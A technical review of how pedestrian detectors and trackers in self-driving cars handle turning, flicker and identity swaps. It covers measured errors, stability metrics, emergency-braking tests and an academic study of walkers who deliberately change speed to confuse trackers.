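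As long as the detector keeps finding the woman, the tracker will probably keep following her through the turn. She is 0.39 metres from her predicted position, which is within the Toronto tracker's gate of 0.6 metres. The match is harder for a tracker that uses overlap, because two boxes 0.6 metres wide and 0.39 metres apart have an overlap of only 0.21. If someone else is closer to the predicted position than she is, the tracker may assign her track to that person. Experimenters have also caused this error on purpose.

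Tracking is harder when a turn is combined with a short gap in detections. If the detector misses the woman in the two frames after she turns, the filter keeps moving her in the old direction. By the third frame she is 0.9 metres from the prediction, outside the gate, so the software starts a provisional track for her while the old one is still active. For a few tenths of a second, the car's list can contain a false pedestrian still walking in the old direction, while the real woman's new track has yet to be confirmed. Taherin and colleagues faced the same trade-off when their software filled gaps with predicted boxes. They allowed two predicted frames in a row, because with five or eight the outdated boxes lowered accuracy.

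## Errors measured on walking test subjects and in recorded traffic

The lags calculated in the previous section depend on invented filter settings. To measure a real tracker's errors, experimenters need to know where the pedestrian actually was. In most driving datasets, people draw boxes around objects by hand, which adds errors. The Toronto team instead attached a GPS antenna to the pedestrian's head.

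### Walks with a GPS antenna

Burnett and colleagues used their own car to record 50 walks, each by a single pedestrian, and released the recordings as a dataset called UofTPed50. In most of them, the pedestrian walks straight across in front of the parked car, at distances from 5 to 35 metres. In others, the pedestrian walks towards or away from the car, jogs along a curve or zig-zags, and in some the car is moving too.

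The GPS equipment had a reported error below 10 centimetres. The team calculated the pedestrian's true velocity from the changes in GPS position, then compared the GPS position and this velocity with the tracker's estimates. The table gives root-mean-square errors, a kind of average that gives large errors more weight.

| Pedestrian's path | Car | Position error | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|
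| Straight across | Still | 0.21 m | 0.18 m/s |
| Towards the car | Still | 0.27 m | 0.21 m/s |
| Towards the car | Moving | 0.51 m | 0.19 m/s |
| Away from the car | Still | 0.31 m | 0.26 m/s |
| Away from the car | Moving | 0.27 m | 0.23 m/s |
| Curve, jogging | Still | 0.32 m | 0.51 m/s |
| Zig-zag | Still | 0.26 m | 0.59 m/s |
| Waits for the car to stop, then crosses | Moving, then still | 0.35 m | 0.46 m/s |

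Changes of direction mainly affected the velocity estimate. Its error was 0.59 metres a second on the zig-zag, more than three times the error of 0.18 for walking straight across. If these errors lasted through a two-second forecast, they would misplace the pedestrian by about 1.2 metres on the zig-zag and 0.4 metres on the straight walk.

The position error was only 5 centimetres larger on the zig-zag than on the straight walk, and distance may explain the difference. The figures for the straight walk match the team's results at 15 metres. At 20 metres, the straight walk gave a position error of 0.26 metres, as large as on the zig-zag, which started about 30 metres away.

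Burnett and colleagues attribute the velocity error to lag in their filter. The example filter from the previous section behaves in a similar way. If the woman turned round every three seconds, that filter's velocity error would average 0.56 metres a second, but its position error would average only 6 centimetres. The detector measures position afresh in every frame, whereas the filter has to work out velocity from several frames, so lag affects velocity much more. The average also conceals a brief, much larger error. A tenth of a second after each turn, the example filter's velocity is wrong by 2.4 metres a second. (That 0.56 is so close to the measured 0.59 is a coincidence, since the filter settings are invented and a real zig-zag doesn't consist of complete reversals.)

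Walking towards a moving car nearly doubled the position error, from 0.27 to 0.51 metres, while the velocity error hardly changed. Burnett and colleagues expected fast relative motion to cause trouble, because it distorts the point cloud and messages from different sensors aren't exactly synchronised. A timing error of 0.05 seconds in a car moving at 5 metres a second would shift every position by 25 centimetres and leave the velocity about right.

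But the same timing error should also matter when the pedestrian walks away from the moving car, and there the position error was slightly lower than with the car parked. The team points out that the relative speed is lower in that case, but at an ordinary walking pace it is only about 3 metres a second lower than when the pedestrian walks towards the car. The team made only four recordings of people walking towards or away from the moving car, so some other difference between the recordings could easily have caused the difference in position error.

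The evidence on turning is also limited. Only six recordings, of two people, include curves or zig-zags, and the pedestrian jogged on the curves, which mixes the effect of speed with that of direction. The two GPS units also disagreed by a constant amount, which the team corrected using the LiDAR position at the start of each recording. This correction would also remove any LiDAR position error that stayed constant throughout a walk. Each recording had only one pedestrian, so the tracker could not confuse them with someone nearby. The trials support the claim that turning causes velocity errors in this tracker, but they give no information about identity swaps or flicker.

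### The Stability Index

The same average error can come from a box that is steadily wrong or from one that shakes from frame to frame. Wang and colleagues designed the Stability Index, which measures shaking by comparing two detections of the same object made half a second apart.

The calculation starts from hand-labelled boxes, which give the object's true position, size and heading in both frames. The software matches each labelled box to a detection, then expresses both detections relative to the labelled object. This removes the object's own movement and turning, leaving only the detector's errors. If the detector places a pedestrian 10 centimetres too far forward in both frames, her position stability is perfect because the error hasn't changed.

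Four scores between 0 and 1 follow:

- Confidence stability is 1 minus the change in the confidence score, after dividing that change by the range the detector's scores normally cover (from the 1st to the 99th percentile).
- Position stability is the overlap of the two boxes when they have the same size and heading and only their centres differ.
- Size stability is the overlap when only the dimensions differ.
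- Heading stability is the overlap when only the headings differ, or 0 if they differ by 45 degrees or more.

The index multiplies the first score by the average of the others:

stability = confidence × (position + size + heading) / 3

Suppose the woman's labelled box is 0.5 metres long, 0.6 wide and 1.7 high, and the detector's confidence scores normally range from 0.10 to 0.90. In one frame, the detector's box matches the labelled box exactly. Half a second later, the detector's box is too far forward, too narrow and slightly turned.

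| | First frame | Half a second later | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.80 | 0.65 | 1 − 0.15 / 0.80 = 0.81 |
| Position | Correct | 0.1 m too far forward | 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67 |
| Size | 0.6 m wide | 0.5 m wide | 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83 |
| Heading | Correct | 20 degrees off | 0.78 |

The pair scores 0.81 × (0.67 + 0.83 + 0.78) / 3 = 0.62. If the detector had missed her in either frame, the pair would have scored 0. A detector's overall score is the average over all pairs, usually multiplied by 100.

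### Eleven detectors on Waymo's recordings

Wang and colleagues calculated the index for 11 detectors on 202 driving recordings from the public Waymo Open Dataset. Ten used only LiDAR, and one, TransFusion, also used cameras. The ranges below run from the least to the most stable detector.

| Stability (0 to 100) | Vehicles | Cyclists | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 80.5–84.9 | 66.1–76.5 | 62.0–74.7 |
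| Confidence | 89.0–92.9 | 80.3–90.0 | 83.2–92.7 |
| Position | 84.2–87.2 | 74.9–80.5 | 69.6–76.5 |
| Size | 90.7–92.7 | 84.9–90.6 | 86.7–89.9 |
| Heading | 91.6–95.7 | 77.4–91.1 | 57.9–78.8 |

Pedestrians would get lower position scores even if a detector's position errors were the same for all road users, so their lower scores don't show that their boxes move further. Shifting a box by 10 centimetres reduces position stability to 0.67 for the woman but only to 0.96 for a car 4.6 metres long.

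This doesn't explain the gap in heading, because the same turn lowers the index less for pedestrians than for cars. Turning the woman's box by 20 degrees gives an index of 0.78, while turning a car's box of 4.6 by 1.9 metres by the same angle gives 0.66. Pedestrians still scored far lower, so the detectors were much less consistent about heading for pedestrians than for cars.

Some of these changes must have been large. Even if its heading changed by almost 45 degrees, the woman's box would score 0.69, because a nearly square box overlaps well with a turned copy of itself. Five of the 11 detectors averaged less than that for pedestrians. If the labelled pedestrians in Waymo's data have boxes of roughly this shape, those detectors must have scored 0 on some pairs, either because the heading changed by 45 degrees or more or because they missed the person in one of the frames. The least stable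 detector, at 57.9, would have scored 0 on at least one pair in six.

Pedestrians don't always move the way they face, which may explain part of the difficulty. *AETHER* (2026), a simulation testbed for self-driving, includes a model of how pedestrians start walking. In 93 per cent of the real starts in which people weren't yet facing the way they were going, they began to move before they finished turning. Someone stepping off the kerb may therefore face along the pavement while moving into the road. Even a correct heading for the bounding box would then be a poor guide to where the person is going.

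Wang and colleagues' figures cast doubt on their conclusion that accuracy and stability have no evident correlation. Across the 11 detectors, the correlation calculated from these figures is 0.90 for pedestrians and 0.83 for vehicles, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Some connection is expected, because missing an object lowers both scores.

Wang and colleagues emphasize the exceptions. TransFusion had the highest accuracy for vehicles, 79.0, but its stability of 82.3 was below that of six less accurate detectors. The researchers suspect that camera images help a detector find objects but give only indirect evidence of their 3D positions. Accuracy still gives a reasonable first estimate of stability, but someone choosing between two good detectors would have to measure both properties.

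### Movement is hard to isolate

The benchmark doesn't establish that movement causes the instability, because Wang and colleagues don't report separate results for people who stand, walk steadily or turn. Pedestrians move differently from vehicles, but they are also smaller and rounder and return fewer laser points, any of which could make their boxes less stable.

Placement does affect stability in their data. CenterPoint, a widely used detector, was less stable at greater distances for every class of road user. Its stability rose with the number of laser points on the object and levelled off at about 125 points. A standing adult returns that many points at about 17 metres with the LiDAR in the previous section's example. Further away, each lost point makes flicker and shaking more likely, even if the person stands still.

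Labelling errors also make it harder to isolate the effect of movement. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) re-examined hand-labelled boxes in driving datasets and found that those around moving objects were misplaced. The error tended to grow with the object's speed but not with its distance from the car. It arose because the annotation process didn't fully account for movement between measurements, and it shifted boxes forwards in some datasets and backwards in others. A detector trained on such labels can learn the same error and score well for reproducing it. This mostly affects vehicles, since few pedestrians move fast enough for the errors to be large.

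To isolate movement, an experiment has to hold everything else constant. The roadside recordings in *MR-LiDAR* (2026) come close to this for speed, with a car passing a 128-beam LiDAR at 10, 30 and 50 kilometres an hour. A less direct method is to score moving and static objects separately. *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (2025) does this for networks that divide the space around the car into small cells and label what fills each one. It counts the label changes between frames for each group of objects. However, the two groups would still differ in more than their movement.

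### Why accuracy and tracking scores hide flicker

Average precision, the standard accuracy score, pools the detections from all frames regardless of their order. A detector that misses a pedestrian in every fifth frame can therefore score as well as one that detects her for eight seconds and then misses her for two.

Waymo's heading-weighted version of average precision has the same limitation, because it scores each frame separately. A detection counts for less the further its heading is from the truth, so a pedestrian's box that is 90 degrees off counts as half a correct detection. A heading that is always 20 degrees too far left lowers the score by as much as one that swings between 20 degrees left and 20 degrees right, although only the swinging heading makes the pedestrian appear to keep turning.

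Tracking scores do use the order of frames, but mainly to check identities. The usual one is multi-object tracking accuracy, or MOTA:

MOTA = 1 − (missed objects + false detections + identity swaps) / labelled objects

The counts cover all frames, so a missed detection affects the score equally wherever it occurs. Wang and colleagues add that a good tracker hides a detector's instability, because it smooths the boxes and continues tracks across gaps in detection before scoring.

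MOTA also gives little weight to identity swaps, because misses and false detections usually far outnumber them. In a public car-tracking benchmark based on the KITTI driving recordings, the Toronto team's tracker scored 82.3 per cent with 1,025 identity swaps. A competing tracker made about a sixth as many swaps, 172, but scored only 0.7 percentage points higher, at 83.0 per cent. Burnett and colleagues blame their tracker's swaps on matching by position alone.

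Identity swaps, which join the paths of different people into one track, matter more when a car uses the tracks to estimate speed. *Comparing Monocular and Multi-View 3D Pedestrian Reconstruction Strategies for Urban Intersection Sensing* (2026) measured pedestrians' speeds with cameras at an urban intersection. A system that used one camera at a time gave a plausible median speed of 1.33 metres a second, but also speeds of up to 40 metres a second. About 1.4 per cent of its frame-by-frame estimates exceeded 12.4 metres a second, the fastest sprint on record. These high speeds came from identity swaps and from jitter in the estimated distance of people far from the camera.

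A second system in the same comparison combined several cameras, and 4.1 per cent of its frame-by-frame speed estimates exceeded the sprint record, mainly because the viewing angles were poor where people passed from one camera's view to the next. Impossible speeds are easy to recognize and discard, but this check would miss a swap between two people walking at similar speeds, because the resulting error is plausible.

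Measures designed to detect flicker have a different weakness. Like the Stability Index, they ignore constant errors. *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking* (Zhang and Wang, 2016) proposed one of the earliest such measures, for boxes in ordinary video. Its fragment error is the number of times an object changes from detected to missed or back, divided by the number of frames minus one. Zhang and Wang also measured how much the centre, scale and proportions of a box vary around the true values. A detector that never finds an object has a fragment error of 0, so they report accuracy as well.

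Suppose a detector misses the woman in 20 frames of a 100-frame crossing. The results depend on how the misses are spread:

| | 20 isolated misses | One gap of 20 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Frames in which the detector finds her | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Fragment error (lower is steadier) | 40 / 99 = 0.40 | 2 / 99 = 0.02 |
| Pairs that score 0 in the Stability Index | Up to 40 of 95 | 25 of 95 |
| Her confirmed track in the Toronto system | Survives | Deleted after 0.5 seconds |

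Accuracy is the same in both cases, and the single long gap scores better on both stability measures, but only the long gap removes her from the car's list. Useful additional measures would be the length of the longest gap or how often gaps exceed the tracker's limit for deleting a track.

### Errors in position, speed and class

The public nuScenes dataset has separate scores for errors in position, size, heading and velocity. These scores cover only the objects a detector finds, so a missed pedestrian doesn't affect them directly. Together with average precision, they make up an overall score. An error of 1.0 or more adds nothing to that score, whether the unit is metres, radians or metres a second.

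An overall score can hide a real improvement. In *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), a change to the software reduced the average heading error from 1.311 to 1.099 radians (75 to 63 degrees), but the overall score stayed the same. The same paper found that velocities calculated from tracks were worse than those calculated from neighbouring frames, because when a track jumps to another object, the calculation counts the jump as movement.

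Detectors can also estimate velocity badly when they estimate position fairly well. *SIREN-Bench* (2026) ran detectors on simulated traffic around emergency vehicles. Their average position error was 0.55 to 0.57 metres, but their velocity error was above 3.1 metres a second, far more than is typical on nuScenes. After checking for mistakes in units and axes, the researchers attributed the velocity error to the traffic's unfamiliar pattern of speeds. This result is some of the more direct evidence that unusual movement can mislead a detector, though simulated images also differ from real ones in many other ways.

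Results also depend on the rule for deciding whether a detection is correct. NuScenes uses the distance between the detected and true centres of an object. *Contour Errors* (2025) compared several rules and found that this one almost never rejects a detection for facing the wrong way. It rejected only 8 detections in total, while rules based on overlap rejected between 50 and 63, counting only those with heading errors above 30 degrees. A 30-degree error moves the nearest corner of a 4.6-metre car by about a metre, which could matter to a car passing close by.

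Class labels need a separate measure, such as how consistently a track keeps one label. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) studied unstable labels on traffic signs filmed from a moving car. Existing models lost 20 to 30 percentage points of average precision when they processed continuous video instead of selected images. Combining each sign's recent labels raised classification accuracy by 10.6 points over labelling every frame separately, so many of the wrong labels were temporary. Although the signs were stationary, blur, changing light, passing obstructions and the recording car's own movement made their labels unstable. These conditions affect pedestrians' labels too.

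### Posture and viewing angle

Few measurements are broken down by what the pedestrian is doing, and the closest recent one concerns posture. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight camera detectors on images of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. It used labelled joints to group the pedestrians by how their legs and elbows were positioned and by viewing angle.

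With a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5 per cent of pedestrians on average. They missed people with straight legs close together 6.8 percentage points more often than people with bent knees or legs apart, and people with straight arms 4.9 points more often than people with a bent elbow. They missed people seen from the side 3.0 points more often than those seen from the front, and 6.3 points more often than those seen from behind. The differences remained among people who appeared large in the image, so distance doesn't explain them.

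The viewing angle matters most for safety because a person crossing the road usually appears side-on to the car. Radar speed readings are also weakest for people who are crossing, as the previous section explained, so a pedestrian in the car's path can be harder than average for both sensors.

Leg position is only an approximate sign of whether a pedestrian is walking. Khoshkdahan and colleagues interpret closed legs as standing still and open legs as walking, but a walker's legs pass each other at every step, and someone walking straight towards the camera can appear to have their legs together throughout. If the difference in miss rates between open and closed legs also holds within a single walk, the detector's confidence score for a pedestrian would rise and fall with each step, about twice a second, and could cross the threshold each time. The researchers couldn't test this because they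 used single images.

Hidden legs had a much larger effect than closed legs. Hiding an ankle, knee or hip raised the miss rate by 21.1 points on average, compared with 12.2 for a wrist, elbow or shoulder and 4.7 for an eye, ear or nose. Parked cars and low walls hide the legs of pedestrians standing behind them. People with hidden legs probably have other body parts hidden too, so the legs alone may not account for the full difference.

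All these effects vary greatly between detectors. The best, Cascade R-CNN, missed only 5.6 per cent of pedestrians and had the smallest differences between postures. The largest difference for legs, 15.7 points, came from a general-purpose detector that had no special training on pedestrians and used a strict threshold of 0.75. A carefully trained system in a current robotaxi may show much smaller differences, but the study didn't include one.

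### Braking tests with reflective clothing

Track tests of automatic emergency braking measure the whole car's response, so they can catch system-level failures. They use ordinary cars with driver assistance, which have fewer sensors than robotaxis. Recent tests have varied the pedestrian's clothing and the lighting but kept the pedestrian's movement the same.

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three small SUVs for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organization. Each car drove at 40 kilometres an hour toward an adult mannequin on a crosswalk at night. The mannequin wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips at the joints. The strips help drivers recognize a person by outlining the movement of the limbs.

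The cars hit the mannequin in 59 per cent of 167 runs. The Subaru Forester hit it in 2 per cent of its runs, the Honda CR-V in 84 per cent and the Mazda CX-5 in 88 per cent. The Honda never slowed for the reflective jacket or the strips. The Mazda slowed for plain black clothes and for the jacket, but never for the strips, even under street lighting. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have made the figure look like separate pieces instead of a whole person, but they consider the cause unclear.

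The American motoring organization AAA ran similar tests with four cars and the fluorescent, reflective clothing that road workers wear. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports five runs for each car, outfit and time of day. At night, the Honda Accord avoided a collision in two of five runs without the work clothes and in none with them. The Chevrolet Malibu improved from one run to three with the work clothes, and the Tesla Model 3 from four to five. The Toyota Camry avoided a collision in every night run with either outfit.

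Five runs are too few to be sure of such differences. The Accord gave a warning in three of its five runs with ordinary clothes and in none of its five with the work clothes. If clothing made no difference, all three warnings would fall in the ordinary-clothes runs by chance about one time in 12. The Honda result is more convincing because Honda's CR-V also failed to respond to reflective clothing in the IIHS tests.

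In both sets of tests, the mannequin always walked straight across, so the results concern appearance and light. AAA's tests also show how much the outcome can vary when the movement stays the same. A robotic platform carried the mannequin at 5 kilometres an hour, always within 10 centimetres of the planned path. In five runs at night with the mannequin in ordinary clothes, the Accord stopped in time twice, hit the mannequin at 17.5 kilometres an hour once, and hit it at full speed without warning twice. Because near-identical runs varied this much, testing whether a hesitant pedestrian is harder to detect than a steady one would require many more than five runs of each.

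## Experiments in which a walker confuses the tracker by movement alone

The Toronto team recorded pedestrians walking alone, so its recordings couldn't show a tracker swapping two people's identities. AdvTraj (short for "adversarial trajectory"), a study led from the University of Arizona, used two people. One pedestrian changed speed close to the other until the tracker exchanged their identities. The camera images were genuine, and nobody interfered with the detector. Earlier attacks on trackers, such as the one in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019), altered what the detector found.

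The main tracker in the study was SORT, a simple design that many later trackers build on. It works entirely in the camera image and, according to the survey *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), combines a Kalman filter with box overlap and the Hungarian algorithm.

### When the wrong pairing scores better

SORT treats 1 minus the overlap as the distance between two boxes, and it picks the pairing with the smallest total. Call the person who changes speed the walker and the other person the target. The tracker exchanges them when

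d(walker's track, target's detection) + d(target's track, walker's detection) < d(walker's track, walker's detection) + d(target's track, target's detection)

provided that nobody else in view fits either track better. Because the total decides, it isn't enough for the walker to stand where the tracker expects the target. The walker's own track also has to lead to the target.

Suppose both people have boxes 0.5 metres wide and move along the same line. The walker was catching up with the target and has just slowed down sharply. The filter hasn't adjusted to this yet, so it predicts the walker at 5.15 metres and the target at 5.00 metres. The detector places the walker at 4.95 metres and the target at 5.15 metres.

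| Pairing | Overlap for the target's track | Overlap for the walker's track | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.54 | 0.43 | 1.03 |
| Exchanged | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

The tracker selects the exchanged pairing by a wide margin. The filter then updates each track with the other person's position, so the next predictions start from the wrong positions and the mistake tends to last.

In this example the tracker has also misjudged the target by 15 centimetres, and without some error of that kind the exchanged pairing could not score better than the correct one. *A note on the triangle inequality for the Jaccard distance* (2016) proves that the distance 1 − overlap obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from one box to another is never longer than the distance by way of a third. If the tracker predicted the target perfectly, the target's track and detection would be the same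 box. The total distance for the exchanged pairing would then be the distance from the walker's prediction to the walker's detection by way of the target. The total for the correct pairing would be the direct distance between the same two boxes, so the exchange could at best tie.

The necessary error can be tiny, though, if the walker's prediction lands exactly on the target. If the target's prediction in the example is 5.14 metres instead of 5.00, it is only 1 centimetre off, yet the tracker chooses the exchanged pairing because its total distance is 0.55, against 0.61 for the correct one. It also chooses the exchanged pairing if the target is predicted 1 centimetre too far ahead, by 0.59 to 0.61. Detector jitter alone easily produces errors of a centimetre, so the tracker can still lose the identity of a target who walks steadily in a straight line.

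A tracker's minimum overlap can remove even this small protection. SORT rejects pairs that overlap too little, and a tracker might do this by counting any overlap below 0.3 as zero before it compares totals. Suppose the tracker predicts the target's position perfectly, the walker is 15 centimetres behind the target, and the walker's predicted position is 15 centimetres ahead of the target. The overlap between the walker and its own predicted position is 0.25, which counts as zero, so the correct pairing totals 1.00. The swapped pairing totals 0.54 + 0.54 = 1.08, so the tracker chooses it.

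### A simulated walker that knows the tracker

Wang and colleagues first tested the idea in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The program that steered the walker was given full information about SORT, the camera and the target's position. In each frame it chose the step that most favoured the exchanged pairing, within a speed limit of 3.5 metres a second. The simulator supplied exact bounding boxes, so detection errors could not cause a swap.

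The resulting paths fell into two patterns. In one, the walker came up behind the target and slowed abruptly, so the tracker's predicted position overshot the walker and landed on the target. In the other, the target passed the walker, who then sped up in the same direction, so the predicted position lagged behind the walker and landed on the target. People move in both ways for ordinary reasons, such as catching up with a friend or hurrying to finish crossing.

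The team ran 100 simulations in each of three scenarios. In the first, people crossed in front of a stopped car. In the second, they walked along the pavement while the car drove past at 20 kilometres an hour. The third used an overhead surveillance camera. The program calculated the walker's movements for SORT, and the team tested whether the same approach worked on five other trackers. For comparison, the team recorded pairs of pedestrians whose paths crossed at random. The table shows the percentage of runs with a swap, with the figure for random paths in brackets.

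| Tracker | Compares appearance | Crossing ahead | Walking alongside | Overhead camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | No | 100 (15) | 100 (6) | 100 (0) |
| ByteTrack | No | 45 (16) | 66 (5) | 89 (0) |
| OC-SORT | No | 69 (15) | 69 (3) | 92 (0) |
| Deep OC-SORT | Yes | 74 (15) | 80 (4) | 93 (0) |
| BoT-SORT | Yes | 78 (12) | 79 (10) | 74 (0) |
| StrongSORT | Yes | 77 (6) | 85 (2) | 84 (0) |

In the two driving scenarios, the walker succeeded in 45 to 85 per cent of runs against the five trackers the program had no information about, compared with 2 to 16 per cent for random paths. The true difference is, if anything, larger, because a deliberate swap counted only if both identities changed places and stayed exchanged, whereas for random paths a transfer in either direction was enough.

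The bracketed figures are more relevant to ordinary traffic. When two people crossed paths in front of the stopped car without trying to confuse the tracker, four of the five other trackers mixed them up in 12 to 16 per cent of runs. The team chose only pairs whose paths crossed and gave both people exactly the same appearance, so these rates don't apply to pedestrians in general.

Three of the trackers compare people's appearance as well as their movement, yet the table shows that the walker fooled them more often than ByteTrack and OC-SORT in the driving scenarios. The identical appearance also explains this result, because comparing appearance can't separate two identical figures. When the team later replayed the paths with 25 combinations of clothing, the swaps remained common. The target's speed made little difference. Success against SORT stayed near 100 per cent at speeds from 0.5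 to 2.5 metres a second, and success against the others fell slightly as the target walked faster.

### Trials with people

A person can't calculate the best step ten times a second, so the team reduced the two patterns to simple changes of speed and tried them in an empty car park. Team members played both roles. A camera on the bonnet of a Toyota Prius filmed them, and the detector was YOLOv5, a standard model for finding objects in camera images. The walker could see the camera and the target but not the tracker's output.

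The team made 40 attempts in each driving scenario, then ran all six trackers on the recordings. The two people wore either similar clothes (both black) or different ones (one black, one white). The table again shows percentages, with the rate for people who simply crossed paths in brackets.

| Tracker | Crossing, similar clothes | Crossing, different clothes | Alongside, similar clothes | Alongside, different clothes |
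|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 37.5 (16) | 37.5 (16) | 30 (15) | 25 (15) |
| ByteTrack | 37.5 (16) | 32.5 (16) | 20 (10) | 20 (5) |
| OC-SORT | 35 (10) | 40 (12) | 40 (5) | 30 (5) |
| Deep OC-SORT | 30 (12) | 32.5 (8) | 45 (20) | 20 (10) |
| BoT-SORT | 37.5 (10) | 17.5 (2) | 20 (5) | 0 (0) |
| StrongSORT | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 15 (0) | 0 (0) |

Success ranged from 0 to 45 per cent, as it did in further trials with a rooftop camera. Different clothing helped the trackers that compare appearance, most clearly BoT-SORT, but made little difference to SORT, ByteTrack and OC-SORT, which ignore appearance.

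The overall effect looks real, although individual figures in the table are uncertain. Counting the rooftop trials, deliberate changes of speed produced more swaps than random paths in 30 of 36 comparisons, and both rates were zero in the other six. These comparisons aren't independent, since every tracker processed the same recordings. For SORT in the crossing scenario, the 37.5 per cent is 15 of 40 attempts, compared with 8 of 50 recordings of people crossing paths. A difference that large would arise by chance about two or three times in 100. Other differences, such as 30 against 15 per cent, could easily be chance.

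The team also tried two BMW SUVs driving side by side past a roadside camera. In 15 attempts in which the driver deliberately changed speed, StrongSORT made no swaps and OC-SORT made ten, with the other trackers in between. The team ran no comparison drives without deliberate speed changes, so it is unclear how many of these swaps would have happened anyway.

### Why people succeeded less often than the program

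Much of the gap comes from timing. The simulated walker adjusted every step to the tracker's latest prediction, but a person had to judge by eye when to slow down. Wang and colleagues describe the trials with people as mainly a proof of concept.

Real detections also helped the walker less than the simulator's exact boxes did. The manoeuvre works best when the two people overlap in the image, but one then hides part of the other, and the detector draws a poor box or none. To balance this effect, the walker was nearer the camera than the target was in half of the trials and further away in the other half.

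Frame rate may also have contributed. The simulation ran at 10 frames a second and the real camera at 30. If someone moving at 3 metres a second stops instantly, the first prediction is 30 centimetres too far ahead at 10 frames a second, but only 10 centimetres too far at 30 frames a second, where the filter also corrects itself three times as often.

The true gap is probably wider than the reported one, because the team used a looser definition of success for people. A track could disappear while one person hid the other, so the team counted a transfer in one direction as a success.

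Many attempts that failed to swap identities still disrupted the tracking, so a low swap rate doesn't mean that a tracker followed the walker reliably. In the rooftop trials, BoT-SORT passed an identity between the two people in about 5 per cent of attempts, but it gave the walker a new identity number in 80 per cent. For StrongSORT the figures were 0 and 60 per cent. The sudden change of speed had put the walker too far from the predicted position, so the tracker started again without any history.

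### Why StrongSORT resisted

According to Wang and colleagues, StrongSORT is harder to confuse because two of its features handle uneven movement. One is its version of the Kalman filter, which multiplies the measurement noise setting by 1 minus the detector's confidence. At a confidence of 0.9, the setting falls to a tenth of its original value, so the filter's estimate moves much closer to the new detection and catches up sooner when someone changes speed.

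The other feature, a method for smoothing tracks across gaps, is a less likely explanation. *StrongSORT* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes it as part of an extended version, StrongSORT++. *Deep OC-SORT* (2023) notes that this version needs offline processing, while StrongSORT itself runs live.

Appearance may matter more than either. When StrongSORT matches detections to tracks, it gives appearance a weight of 0.98 and motion only 0.02, though their actual influence also depends on the scales of the two measures. A change of speed has little effect on such a tracker as long as the two people look different. This would fit the simulation, where StrongSORT used the same filter but the figures looked identical, and it failed in 77 to 85 per cent of runs. However, the simulated walker was also far more skilful, so the comparison doesn't prove that appearance made the difference.

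Relying on appearance is not enough to prevent swaps. DeepSORT, an older tracker that matches mainly on appearance and uses motion only to rule out unlikely pairs, did worst of all. Deliberate changes of speed caused swaps in 50 to 75 per cent of the trials with people. Even when people just crossed paths, it confused them in 22.5 to 40 per cent of recordings.

The difference may come from how the two trackers store appearance. According to Du and colleagues, DeepSORT stores a person's appearance from the last 100 frames and compares a new detection with the closest stored example. When two people overlap, the box around one contains part of the other, and a single example stored from such a frame can later cause a false match. StrongSORT keeps a running average in which each new frame counts for a tenth, so one bad frame has less effect.

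### From a swap to an emergency stop

The trials with people didn't use driving software, so they can't show whether any of the swaps would have changed what a car did. Wang and colleagues tested this in one simulated case with Apollo. The car drove towards two pedestrians walking on the pavement, parallel to the road. When both walked at a steady 1 metre a second, Apollo passed them normally.

In the second version, the walker came up behind the target and then stopped, and Apollo assigned the walker's identity to the target. Apollo therefore joined the walker's earlier path to the target's, which made the target appear to turn towards the road, although both people had walked in straight lines. Apollo predicted that the target would cross its lane and made an emergency stop.

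This is a system-level failure, since the car braked hard for no reason and a vehicle behind could have hit it. But the study reports only one case and doesn't estimate how often a swap leads to braking. It also didn't test the more dangerous possibility, in which a swap makes someone stepping into the road appear to be walking past.

### Cameras, depth and later work

All six trackers in the main experiments worked with flat boxes in a camera image, which makes swaps easier. If two people of the same height stand directly in line with the camera, 10 and 11 metres away, the farther person's box is about 9 per cent smaller in each direction and fits inside the nearer person's box, covering about 83 per cent of its area. A LiDAR tracker can use boxes seen from above, which wouldn't overlap at all. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest adding depth information, from LiDAR or several cameras,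 as a defence, but they didn't test it.

The example filter from the section on tracking mathematics suggests how much depth might help. If someone jogging at 3 metres a second stops abruptly, the filter's prediction runs at most 0.39 metres too far ahead. Two people's centres can hardly be closer than about 0.5 metres, so the prediction stops 0.11 metres short of a target directly in front. If the tracker predicts the target's position well and matches by distance, the correct pairing totals about 0.39 metres and the swapped one 0.61, so the tracker keeps the identities correct. But if the detector also misses the jogger in the first two frames after the stop, the prediction runs 0.9 metres ahead, past the target, and a small error in the target's prediction can again cause a swap.

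Matching in three dimensions by the distance between centres is realistic, since the winning entry in Waymo's 2020 tracking contest used it because it worked better than overlap (*1st Place Solutions for Waymo Open Dataset Challenges*, 2020). Ordinary distance also obeys the triangle inequality, so the condition for a swap stays the same, but the walker has to meet it on the ground, where bodies can't overlap.

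Research on recorded traffic also suggests that identity swaps between neighbouring objects are a minor problem for 3D trackers. *SimpleTrack* (2021) found that, in Waymo's public data, tracks ended too early caused 91 per cent of the changes in identity number for pedestrians and 95 per cent for vehicles. Wrong matches therefore caused less than a tenth. *Immortal Tracker* (2021) reached a similar conclusion and removed 96 per cent of identity changes by continuing to predict the positions of objects that the detector had lost. Both studies used ordinary traffic, where nobody was trying to cause a swap.

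However, real driving systems share the basic mechanism. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) points out that Apollo, Autoware and the driver-assistance software OpenPilot all use versions of the Kalman filter. A filter that follows sudden changes of speed more closely would be harder to mislead, but Wang and colleagues warn that tuning it this way could cause more swaps in ordinary traffic, where most people move steadily. They also suggest more flexible motion models. Their only evidence for any of these remedies is the comparison between existing trackers.

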